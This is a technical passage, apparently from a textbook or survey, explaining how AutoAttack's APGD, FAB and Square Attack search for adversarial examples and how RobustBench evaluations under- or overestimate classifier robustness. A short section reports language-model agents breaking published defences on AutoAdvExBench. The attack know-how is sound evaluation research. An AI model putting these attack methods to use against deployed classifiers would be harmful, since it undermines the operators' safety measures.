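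Restarts are a simpler way to find more adversarial examples. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) ran a version of APGD five times on 700 ImageNet pictures, with a limit on the sum of the changes to all entries. The first run succeeded on 88.71% of the pictures, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.43%. The other random starts thus found adversarial examples for 26 pictures that the first run had missed.

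## How four attacks are combined into one lower bound

Repeated runs of APGD find some adversarial examples that a single run misses, but every run follows the same kind of gradient. If a network's gradient carries little information, all the runs are likely to fail on the same pictures. AutoAttack therefore combines two versions of APGD with two attacks that search in other ways. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the nearest point at which the network's answer changes. Square Attack changes random squares of the picture and needs only the network's scores.

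### FAB and the nearest boundary

APGD searches a ball of fixed radius around the input for a point that the model misclassifies. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduced FAB, which searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification. FAB succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than the ball's radius.

The decision boundary between the correct class $y$ and another class $j$ is the set of pictures on which the two scores are equal. In a deep network this surface is curved. FAB replaces it with a flat one by treating both scores as straight-line functions near the current picture $x^{(t)}$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance to the flat boundary is then

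$$d_j = \frac{\big|f_y(x^{(t)}) - f_j(x^{(t)})\big|}{\big\|\nabla f_y(x^{(t)}) - \nabla f_j(x^{(t)})\big\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of all the entries. FAB heads for the class with the smallest distance, which need not be the class with the second-highest score. Take the photograph of a cat from the first section, with 4.1 for "cat" and 3.6 for "dog", and suppose "frog" gets 3.3. The gap is 0.5 for "dog" and 0.8 for "frog". But if the denominator is 10 for "dog" and 40 for "frog", the boundary with "dog" is 0.05 away and the boundary with "frog" only 0.02. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, only "frog" is within reach.

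FAB then computes two moves: $\delta_t$, the shortest move from the current picture to the flat boundary, and $\delta_0$, the shortest move to it from the original picture $x$. Both keep the colour values between 0 and 1 wherever possible. The next picture is a mixture of the two results:

$$x^{(t+1)} = (1-\tau)\big(x^{(t)} + 1.05\,\delta_t\big) + \tau\big(x + 1.05\,\delta_0\big), \qquad \tau = \min\Big(\frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_t\| + \|\delta_0\|},\; 0.1\Big)$$

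The factor 1.05 takes each move slightly past the flat boundary, which helps the search cross the real one. These constants are for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The term with $\tau$ pulls the search towards the original picture. DeepFool, an older attack that also treats the boundary as flat, lacks this pull and stops at the first wrong answer, so its changes are often larger than necessary.

When FAB reaches a wrong answer, it records the picture if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues, following the boundary to find closer adversarial examples. It then refines the closest one with three steps of interpolation. For example, if the correct class leads by 0.4 on the original picture and trails by 0.1 on the adversarial example, linear interpolation estimates that the classes tie one fifth of the way back to the original. FAB tests that point and repeats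 the calculation on the shorter segment.

One run of FAB gives a result for every budget, because it records a distance. A picture with an adversarial example at distance 0.02 counts as an error for every $\epsilon$ of 0.02 or more. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change FAB's result, since the top and bottom of the fraction for $d_j$ change by the same factor. On a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the scores by a million and choosing a longer step reduced this to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without either change.

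The basic version of FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at each iteration, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. Targeted FAB aims at one wrong class and needs only the gradient of the difference between that class's score and the correct class's, although any wrong answer still counts as a success. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted ones on 32 CIFAR-10 networks, and the targeted runs reduced accuracy further on 29 of them.

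FAB still depends on the direction of the gradient. In the two-entry example from earlier sections, the gradient at the centre points along the horizontal axis. Starting there, FAB stays on the axis and returns (1.5, 0), which is outside the disc of radius 1. The nearest boundary point is only 0.83 away, in a direction the gradient doesn't point in. A random search could easily succeed, since a jump straight up to (0, 1) gives a loss of 2, well above the threshold of 1.5.

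### Square Attack and random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built their method on random search, an optimization technique from the 1960s. The attack proposes a random change, keeps it if the margin falls and otherwise discards it. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each of the three colours by the full $\epsilon$, at random.
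2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random between adding $2\epsilon$ and subtracting $2\epsilon$ throughout the square.
3. Clip every value to the budget and to the valid range.
4. Keep the new picture if its margin is lower. Stop if the answer is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2.

The doubled $\epsilon$ lets a value cross its whole range in one step. Suppose a colour value began at 100 out of 255, the budget is 8 and the value is now 108. Subtracting 16 takes it to 92, while adding 16 would take it to 124, which step 3 clips back to 108. Nearly every value therefore stays at one end of its range, where successful $\ell_\infty$ changes usually lie.

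The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, for the same reason that APGD shortens its steps. In AutoAttack, the first square covers 80% of the image, and the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, the side of the square shrinks from 29 pixels to 4.

The attack uses squares because the early layers of most image classifiers apply small filters, often three pixels by three, at every position, and a change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole patch. A six-by-six square contains 16 complete three-by-three patches, a four-by-nine rectangle of the same area contains 14, and a strip two pixels wide contains none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square contains the most complete patches for its area. In tests on an ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of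 pixels at scattered positions with independent signs. The stripes are also surprisingly effective. On another ImageNet network, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the pictures where the attack succeeded.

The $\ell_2$ version must keep the total change within a limit, so it can't push every value to an extreme. It picks two windows, removes the change in one and uses the freed allowance in the other.

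SPSA, the score-based attack that Uesato and colleagues used, estimates a slope from two nearby points. Square Attack never estimates a slope, so small bumps in the loss affect it much less. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, PGD with 100 restarts left 59.8% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, while a single run of Square Attack left 16.7%. Adversarial examples for this network are plentiful, but PGD misses many of them because the network's gradients are misleading.

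Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which makes it weaker on networks whose gradients are useful. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 53.10% accuracy under Square Attack and 44.28% under APGD with targeted DLR. Andriushchenko and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that Square Attack finds the worst case either. It covers a variant of the attack on smooth functions without a budget, and shows only that the search approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero.

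### The standard sequence

The standard version of AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, with the same settings for every network. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes used on a picture when all four attacks fail. Forward passes compute the scores, and backward passes compute gradients.

| Attack | Search | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
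| APGD with targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unchanged picture. This covers all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and nine of the 999 in ImageNet.

AutoAttack skips pictures that the network already gets wrong and runs each attack only on those for which all earlier attacks failed. This saves time without changing the result, because one adversarial example is enough to count a picture as an error. Apart from random variation, the order of the attacks therefore affects only the running time, so it makes sense to put fast and effective attacks early. Very robust networks take the longest to test, because most pictures go through all four attacks.

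The order in which the attacks run affects how useful each one appears. If FAB runs third and finds no new adversarial examples, it might still have found almost all of them by itself. To compare the attacks fairly, Croce and Hein also tested each one separately on all the correctly classified images.

### Scoring by the worst result

AutoAttack counts a picture as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. The error it reports is therefore at least that of the best single attack, and it is higher if another attack succeeds on at least one picture where the best attack failed. Two CIFAR-10 networks show how much this can matter, one by Kim and Wang and one with the k-winners-take-all defence (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2020).

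| Accuracy under | Kim and Wang | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.51% | 79.28% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 56.64% | 39.99% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 35.93% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 35.41% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 61.30% | 20.44% |
| All four | 34.22% | 18.50% |

On Kim and Wang's network, FAB was the best single attack, but of the 10,000 test pictures, the other attacks found adversarial examples for 119 that FAB had missed. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack did best there, and the two versions of APGD added 194 pictures that it had missed, although each version alone was much weaker than Square Attack.

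A tester who reported only the lowest of the four separate accuracies would miss the pictures on which only the other attacks succeed. Averaging the four would be worse, because a weak attack would raise the average and make the network look more robust.

### The 2020 results

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from papers on adversarial defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The largest drop was for a defence on MNIST, from 64.25% to 0%. For the remaining network, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, slightly above the published 52.81%, which came from a version of PGD with 180 restarts that needed far more computation.

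Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks, so small differences mean little. The large differences are hard to explain this way. They show that the original tests missed many adversarial examples, but not that AutoAttack found them all. On k-winners-take-all, for example, a run of Square Attack with more queries and restarts found many more.

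The study also compared each attack with the one that did best on the same network. The table shows each attack's largest shortfall in the main results.

| Attack | Largest shortfall | Accuracy it left | Accuracy the best attack left |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with targeted DLR | under 12 points | 32.34% | 20.44% |
| Targeted FAB | 59 points | 79.28% | 20.44% |
| Square Attack | 70 points | 71.43% | 0.53% |
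| APGD with cross-entropy | 89 points | 89.48% | 0.00% |

The figure for Square Attack understates its worst shortfall, which is also about 89 points. On one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's appendix, Square Attack left 88.55% accuracy, while APGD with targeted DLR left 0.01%.

Three of the four attacks can therefore fail almost completely on a network that another attack defeats. APGD with targeted DLR is the most dependable, and the best choice for a tester who can run only one. But it did worst on k-winners-take-all, where the gradient is unreliable and Square Attack was needed. Square Attack also gave the lowest accuracy of any single attack on the MNIST networks, one of which comes with certificates.

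### Which attacks are needed

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack adds to the sequence, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, three ordinary robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard and one network with the k-winners-take-all defence. The table gives the attack error at $\epsilon = 8/255$ for attacks run without random starts or averaging over several gradients.

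| Attacks run so far | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + APGD with targeted DLR | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the ordinary models, FAB and Square Attack together fooled one network on one picture that the APGD attacks had missed, and found nothing new on the others. They also took up most of the running time. For Model 1, the two APGD attacks took 556 of the sequence's 2,449 seconds. Random starts also made almost no difference. On k-winners-take-all, however, Square Attack added 10.9 points to the lower bound.

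Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and reserving the full ensemble for models suspected of gradient masking. The 2020 results support using fewer attacks on standard models. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network in that study, the full ensemble reduced accuracy to 59.53%, and APGD with targeted DLR alone reduced it to 59.54%, a difference of one image. But on a network by Wang and Zhang, the ensemble reduced accuracy to 29.35%, while the best version of APGD reduced it only to 33.61%, because FAB found many adversarial examples that APGD missed.

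The weakness of the recommendation is that a tester has to suspect masking before running the attack that best reveals it. For a new defence, the full sequence is worth the extra computation. The shorter one makes more sense for repeated tests during development, or for variants of a training method whose gradients have already been checked with other attacks. Other selections of attacks are also possible. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to choose attacks from a larger pool for a fixed number of queries.

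### Checking that a success is real

AutoAttack's error is a lower bound on robust error only if every picture it counts as a success is permitted and misclassified. Each attack clips its result to the ball, but later processing can change the picture. For example, the usual threat model allows fractional colour values, but an attacker who must submit an ordinary image file has to round them to whole numbers. Rounding can move the picture outside the ball or make the network classify it correctly.

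Rounding can move the picture outside the ball. Under $\ell_\infty$, this can't happen with a budget of exactly eight colour steps. If a value began at 100, for example, anything between 92 and 108 rounds to a whole number in the same range. But some papers use $\epsilon = 0.031$, which is 7.905 steps, so a value that has moved by the full budget rounds to a change of 8 and breaks the limit. Under $\ell_2$, rounding all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can increase the distance by up to about 0.11, more than a fifth of the usual budget of 0.5.

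Rounding can also make the network classify the picture correctly again. FAB's results are the most vulnerable because they lie just across the decision boundary. The remedy is to save the final picture in the form the threat model requires, measure its distance from the original, and run the network on that exact picture.

### Classifiers with random answers

The bound also assumes that the network always gives the same answer to the same picture. Randomized defences break this assumption. Let $q(x')$ be the probability that the network answers wrongly on the changed picture $x'$. Robust error and attack error become

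$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} q(x')\Big], \qquad E_A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[q(A(x,y))\big]$$

The attacker must choose the picture before knowing the noise, and $E_A$ is still at most $R$. The tester estimates $E_A$ by running the network several times on the finished adversarial examples and averaging the errors. More runs reduce the sampling error in this estimate.

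Counting an attack as successful whenever the network makes one mistake during the search would overstate the error. If every picture in the ball has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, the robust error for the original picture is 5%. After 100 independent queries, the chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. A tester who counted any such mistake as a success would report an error of nearly 100%, which is not a lower bound on the robust error of 5%.

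If the tester does score the finished examples on new draws, stopping at the first mistake causes the opposite problem and makes the network look too robust. The search keeps a picture that fooled the network once by luck, and the network usually classifies it correctly the next time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) identifies this as a bug in the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which inflated the measured robustness of diffusion purification. The paper instead used PGD with exact gradients averaged over ten draws of the noise, and reported 55.96% accuracy for DiffPure, a well-known purification defence, compared with a published 70.64%. With the bug fixed, AutoAttack gave results similar to PGD's but took much more computation.

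Averaging over a randomized defence's draws, as described earlier, steers the search towards pictures that the defence misclassifies on most draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step in APGD and had Square Attack keep a change only if it lowered the average loss over 20 runs. They left FAB out of the ensemble because its adversarial examples lie on the decision boundary, where a small random change can undo them. On one randomized CIFAR-10 defence, accuracy was about 63% under FAB and about 12% under APGD with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was the best loss in these tests, probably because maximizing it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the model's answer has become wrong. Accuracy under the ensemble was below the published figure in all nine randomized tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

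Combining several attacks adds another way for luck to inflate the measured error. Suppose two attacks each produce an example that fools the network half the time. If the tester runs each example five times and reports the higher error rate, the reported error averages about 62% instead of 50%. Croce and Hein used five runs to select the most successful example for each picture, then measured accuracy on the selected examples. Using new random draws for that final measurement removes the bias.

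An attacker who knows the noise in advance can do much better, because a different change can exploit each draw $r$. Writing $\mathrm{wrong}(x', r)$ for 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise,

$$\max_{x'} \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{wrong}(x', r)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{x'} \mathrm{wrong}(x', r)\Big]$$

The left side is the robust error for one picture when the noise is secret, and the right side is the error when the attacker knows the noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measured both on one purification model and found 47.27% accuracy with secret noise and 16.80% with known noise. The second figure applies to a network whose random seed has leaked, but it would overstate the error if the seed were secret.

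Researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). One option is to fix the seed and test the resulting deterministic network, for which the ordinary bound holds. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) did this with DiffPure. In the same test, the fixed version kept 67% accuracy and the random version kept 88%, so most of the measured robustness didn't come from unpredictability.

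Randomness can also make all four attacks miss adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that mask their gradients but remain partly vulnerable to Square Attack. Combining several such networks and choosing among them at random defeated Square Attack too. These combinations nearly matched the best known accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

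## Where AutoAttack still overestimates robustness

AutoAttack runs four searches, but its error can still be lower than the robust error, just as a single attack's can. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the ultimate attack.

### A network that defeats all four attacks

A simple construction shows how much AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. We start with a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy is 70% at $\epsilon = 8/255$. We choose 100 of the 3,072 colour values and toss a coin for each to make a secret list of "odd" and "even". We then add a check to the network that rounds the 100 values to whole numbers out of 255 and tests whether each is odd or even as listed. If all 100 match, the network returns the class with the second-highest score. Otherwise it answers as before.

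An attacker who knows the list can match it by changing each of the 100 values by at most one step, and the budget allows eight steps per value. Every picture that used to be safe now has an adversarial example, so robust accuracy is 0%.

Each picture tried by an attack that doesn't use the list has a $2^{-100}$ chance, about $10^{-30}$, of matching it. AutoAttack tries fewer than 10,000 pictures per input. The scores are also the same whether 50 or 99 of the values match, so neither the gradient attacks nor Square Attack can use them to get closer to a match. AutoAttack would report 70% or slightly more, just as it did for the original network.

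An adaptive attacker, who reads the network's code first, can find the list and defeat the network at once.

A defence can also defeat AutoAttack without anyone intending it, because researchers publish the ideas that score well against it. Like choosing a network by its PGD score, this selection favours defences with a large search gap as well as those that are robust. Croce and colleagues call this danger "overadaptation" to AutoAttack.

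### Admission rules and warnings

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time and differ from one defence to the next, which makes them hard to standardize. Even experts who try them can miss the weak point. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues looked at recent defences whose inventors had already run adaptive attacks, and broke many of them with new ones. Croce and colleagues noticed that the same few features kept recurring in such defences. They decided to run AutoAttack on every network in the RobustBench leaderboard, but to admit only networks without those features. A network must meet three conditions:

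1. Its gradients with respect to the picture are generally not zero. Otherwise a tester has to rely on attacks without gradients, which tend to be weaker.
2. It always gives the same answer to the same picture. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and changes the definition of robust accuracy.
3. It does not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies a picture. Backpropagation through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

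The inventors must also publish a paper and share the network, and the maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. Croce and colleagues admit that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, because they exclude any robust defence that violates one of them. The researchers preferred to test fewer networks reliably, and promised to relax the conditions when someone finds a standard test for the excluded defences. The conditions remove common reasons for AutoAttack to fail, but the network with the secret list would meet all three.

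AutoAttack gained another safeguard after tests of the k-winners-take-all defence. The defence's inventors had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with Square Attack accounting for much of the drop. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, which reduced accuracy to 7.40%. Since then, AutoAttack has printed a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks, which is more than 20 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding where the gradient attacks fail, so it can't appear when all four attacks miss the same images.

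The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy. Anyone with a stronger attack on a listed network can submit the result, and the ranking uses the lower figure. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for $\ell_\infty$ changes had 99 entries. The best known accuracy was below AutoAttack's estimate for 16 of them, by at most 0.13 points in 11 cases. The two figures were equal for the other 83, but this may only mean that nobody had submitted a stronger attack.

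The leader at that time was a very large network whose developers had added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. It classified 93.68% of unchanged pictures correctly, and both columns listed its robust accuracy as 73.71%. For ImageNet, the list that Croce and colleagues distributed with their software in May 2026 ranked a network called MIMIR first, with a robust accuracy of 59.68% at the smaller budget of 4/255. That list has only one figure per network, so it doesn't show how far other attacks lowered AutoAttack's estimates.

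### Defences with large corrections

The largest corrections on the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all concern defences with an unusual component. Four of the five networks below add something to an existing robust network. For these, the last column gives the best known accuracy of the existing network alone.

| Defence | Data | AutoAttack | Best known | Without the addition |
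|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| MeanSparse, larger network | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |

Under AutoAttack, each of the four additions seemed to improve the original network, but after the corrections, each network with an addition had lower accuracy than its original. This removes the evidence that the additions helped. It doesn't prove that they did harm, because every figure is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack might also lower the accuracy of the original networks.

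Stable Neural ODE, from 2021, adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. AutoAttack overestimated its robustness, which was corrected by attacking the original network, without the block, and testing the defended network on the resulting images. The defended network misclassified many of them, although AutoAttack had found no adversarial examples for the same inputs. The block had made the gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples without removing them.

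MeanSparse, from 2024, modifies a network after training. It replaces values inside the network that lie close to their average with the average itself, to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit. Within that range, a small change in a value has no effect on the output, so no gradient passes through. Running both versions of APGD with a smooth substitute for this step when computing the gradient corrected the overestimate. Athalye and colleagues had used the same technique against non-differentiable defences in 2018.

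The leaderboard marks the AutoAttack results for k-winners-take-all and Stable Neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse. On the MeanSparse networks, Square Attack evidently broke few or no images that the gradient attacks had missed. The lack of a warning was therefore poor evidence that the MeanSparse scores were right, and one of those scores would have put MeanSparse in first place.

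Sometimes a defense's own developers find that its robust accuracy is lower than it is under AutoAttack. MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, has 70.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 69.71% under its developers' adaptive attack.

### Purification defences

Diffusion purification is random, so it violates RobustBench's second condition. As described earlier, tests with correct gradients and enough noise samples found much lower robust accuracy than the first evaluations did. For DiffPure, the figure fell from 70.64% to 55.96%.

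One response is to purify each picture several times and return the most frequent answer. This can make a weak attack look much weaker. Suppose an attack finds a changed picture that fools the classifier on 30% of the draws. A vote over 11 independent draws is then wrong only when at least six are wrong, which happens about 8% of the time. But if a better attack finds a picture that works on 70% of the draws, the vote is wrong about 92% of the time. Voting therefore protects a picture only if no permitted change fools the classifier on more than half of the draws, and a weak attack can't establish that.

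Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and found that the robustness of the voting versions also collapsed. A second group confirmed the result with a separate testing framework, DiffHammer. Talluri suggests testing randomized defences with at least 50 draws.

### Ensembles assembled by a program

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, gave the choice to a program called AutoAE. It starts with an empty ensemble and a pool of attacks. At each step, it considers every attack $A$ in the pool and every permitted number of iterations $t$, and adds the pair with the largest gain per iteration:

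$$\frac{Q(\text{ensemble with } A \text{ run for } t \text{ iterations}) - Q(\text{ensemble})}{t}$$

Here $Q$ is the share of images on which at least one attack in the ensemble succeeds. AutoAE stops when no addition raises $Q$ or when the next addition would exceed the iteration limit.

Suppose attack X succeeds on 40 pictures in 50 iterations, Y on 60 in 100, and Z on 30 in 50. AutoAE adds X first because it has the best rate, 0.8 pictures per iteration. If X also succeeds on 35 of Y's pictures and five of Z's, Y and Z would each add 25 new pictures, Y at a rate of 0.25 per iteration and Z at 0.5. AutoAE therefore adds Z next, although Y alone succeeds on twice as many pictures as Z.

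This method comes with a guarantee. Let $T$ be the total number of iterations in AutoAE's ensemble, and let $\Delta$ be its current shortfall compared with the best ensemble that anyone could build from the same pool with $T$ iterations. Adding that entire best ensemble would make up at least $\Delta$. The joint gain from several attacks is never more than the sum of their separate gains, because they may succeed on the same pictures. At least one of them must therefore gain $\Delta/T$ or more per iteration. AutoAE picks the highest rate available, so a step of $t$ iterations gives

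$$\Delta_{\text{new}} \le \Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}\Big)\,\Delta$$

When the steps have used all $T$ iterations, AutoAE reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible success rate.

The guarantee covers the network and pictures used to build the ensemble, and it compares AutoAE only with other ensembles from the same pool. If every attack in the pool fails on a picture, the best ensemble fails on it too, and the guarantee gives no information about robust error.

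Liu et al. used a pool of 11 attacks, including versions of APGD and FAB, and allowed at most 1,000 iterations. They built one ensemble for $\ell_\infty$ changes and one for $\ell_2$ changes, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two networks that ranked only 49th and 14th on their leaderboards. The ensembles contained four and three attacks. They then ran both ensembles, unchanged, on 45 highly ranked RobustBench networks. For 29 of these networks, the accuracy was lower than the best known figure.

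| Networks | Tested | Below best known | Size of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 20 | 15 | 0.01 to 0.09 points, and 0.46 in one case |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 15 | 4 | 0.01 to 0.04 points, and 3.28 in one case |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0.02 to 0.07 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 5 | 0.18 to 1.44 points |

Of the 29 improvements, 22 are smaller than 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, 0.04 points is four pictures out of 10,000, a small but real improvement. The 0.46-point improvement was on GAIRAT, the defence that had looked robust to PGD because of the scale of its scores.

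An older program, Composite Adversarial Attack (CAA), builds a separate sequence of attacks for each defence, with each attack starting from the previous one's result. AutoAE did better than CAA on nine of the 13 networks with CAA results and equalled it on three, even though it used the same ensemble for every network under a given kind of change.

Two of AutoAE's results are much larger than the rest and hard to accept without further checks. The 3.28-point drop came from a network with ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy under $\ell_2$ changes fell from 67.68% to 64.40%. For the other result, Liu and colleagues built an ensemble specifically for the CIFAR-10 network that led their $\ell_\infty$ table. They reported that the network's accuracy was 46.3% under this ensemble, compared with 66.53% under their general one. But the specific ensemble consists of four familiar gradient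 attacks with 664 iterations in total, and AutoAttack includes two of them. The ensemble would have had to find adversarial examples for about 2,000 test pictures that AutoAttack and several other attacks all missed. A measurement error seems more likely. Publishing the changed pictures would settle the question, because anyone could then check their distances and labels.

The 2026 leaderboards omit these two results and AutoAE's smaller improvements. The "best known" column therefore records only accepted submissions, and the literature may contain lower figures. For instance, Talluri mentions that the Margin Decomposition attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

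How much AutoAttack overestimates robustness depends on the kind of network. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, an attack called MALT lowered the leading network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, or by one image. An adaptive attack lowered the count for the MeanSparse version of the same network by 253 images. When many different attacks agree to within a few images on an adversarially trained network, AutoAttack probably misses little that current methods can find. These attacks may still all miss the same adversarial examples, since most of them follow the gradient in small steps. AutoAE's pool, for example, has no attack that works without gradients.

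A correction of several points usually means that some component was blocking the search for adversarial examples. The corrected figure may still be too high, because it comes from the first attack that got around that component. Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced the robust accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network to 7.40%, but an adaptive evaluation cited on the leaderboard reduced that of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

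### Attacks written by AI agents

The main argument for a fixed ensemble is that adaptive attacks need experts. AI agents that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it would weaken this argument. Such an agent could find the secret list in the example above, which AutoAttack has no realistic chance of matching.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can defeat published defences against adversarial examples without human help. Some of the defences are written like homework exercises, and others use the original research code. The paper's agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the defences in research code. With a stronger language model, it broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of those in research code.

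The stronger model did worse on the exercises but better on the real research code, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on that code. Carlini and colleagues argue that the benchmark measures useful ability directly, because researchers already do the work of breaking these defences and could immediately use a model that did it. The success rates date from March 2025 and no longer indicate what current agents can do, because AI models have improved so much since then.

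Better agents would raise the lower bound on robust error, but an agent's failure would still not prove that no adversarial example exists. Adaptive evaluation also matters for language models. Talluri describes a defended model on which the attack success rate rose from 2% to 50% when researchers changed the search objective.

### Whether the score is a guide to practice

The criticisms so far concern how well AutoAttack estimates robust error, but Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object to the benchmark itself. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, they argue that AutoAttack's changes to images at $\epsilon = 8/255$ are unrealistically strong, because a simple program can detect them. A system could therefore reject the altered images before they do any damage.

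Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A standard classification method then learns to recognize attacked pictures from the strengths of the waves. One version uses the picture itself, and another uses values from inside the network. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and the detector missed it:

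$$\text{success under detection} = \text{attack success rate} \times \text{share of attacked pictures that the detector misses}$$

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every image. With the detector in place, its success rate was between 0% and 7%, depending on the version of the detector. Two older attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, also fooled the undefended network on every image, but they still succeeded 41% to 55% of the time with the detector in place. The detector's accuracy on these two attacks was close to chance.

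Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on small images apply to larger ones. Against one version of the detector, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 11% on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels to about 4% at 64 by 64. DeepFool's fell only from 53% to 48%. AutoAttack was still easy to detect when they tested it with other budgets. They worry that such a strong benchmark could discourage work on defences that would be useful in practice.

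AutoAttack's pictures were easier to detect than those from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack because AutoAttack changed them more than necessary. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that fools the network, while AutoAttack's APGD and Square Attack may use the whole budget, since the threat model gives no advantage to smaller changes. The networks in this experiment had no adversarial training, so a tiny change was enough to fool them.

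However, the experiment is weak evidence about robust error, because none of its ready-made attacks tried to avoid the detector. Their low success rates don't show that the detector would stop an attacker who adapts. An attacker who knew that the system rejects suspicious pictures would search for ones that fool the classifier and the detector together. The guided denoiser described earlier also looked strong against attacks that ignored it, until Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and the classifier together.

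Croce and colleagues accept that a high rank on their benchmark doesn't guarantee that a classifier is safe in a real deployment, because the threat models may not represent realistic attacks. They argue that the benchmark is still useful because a fixed threat model makes it possible to compare training methods, and because robustness to small norm-bounded changes has uses outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret.

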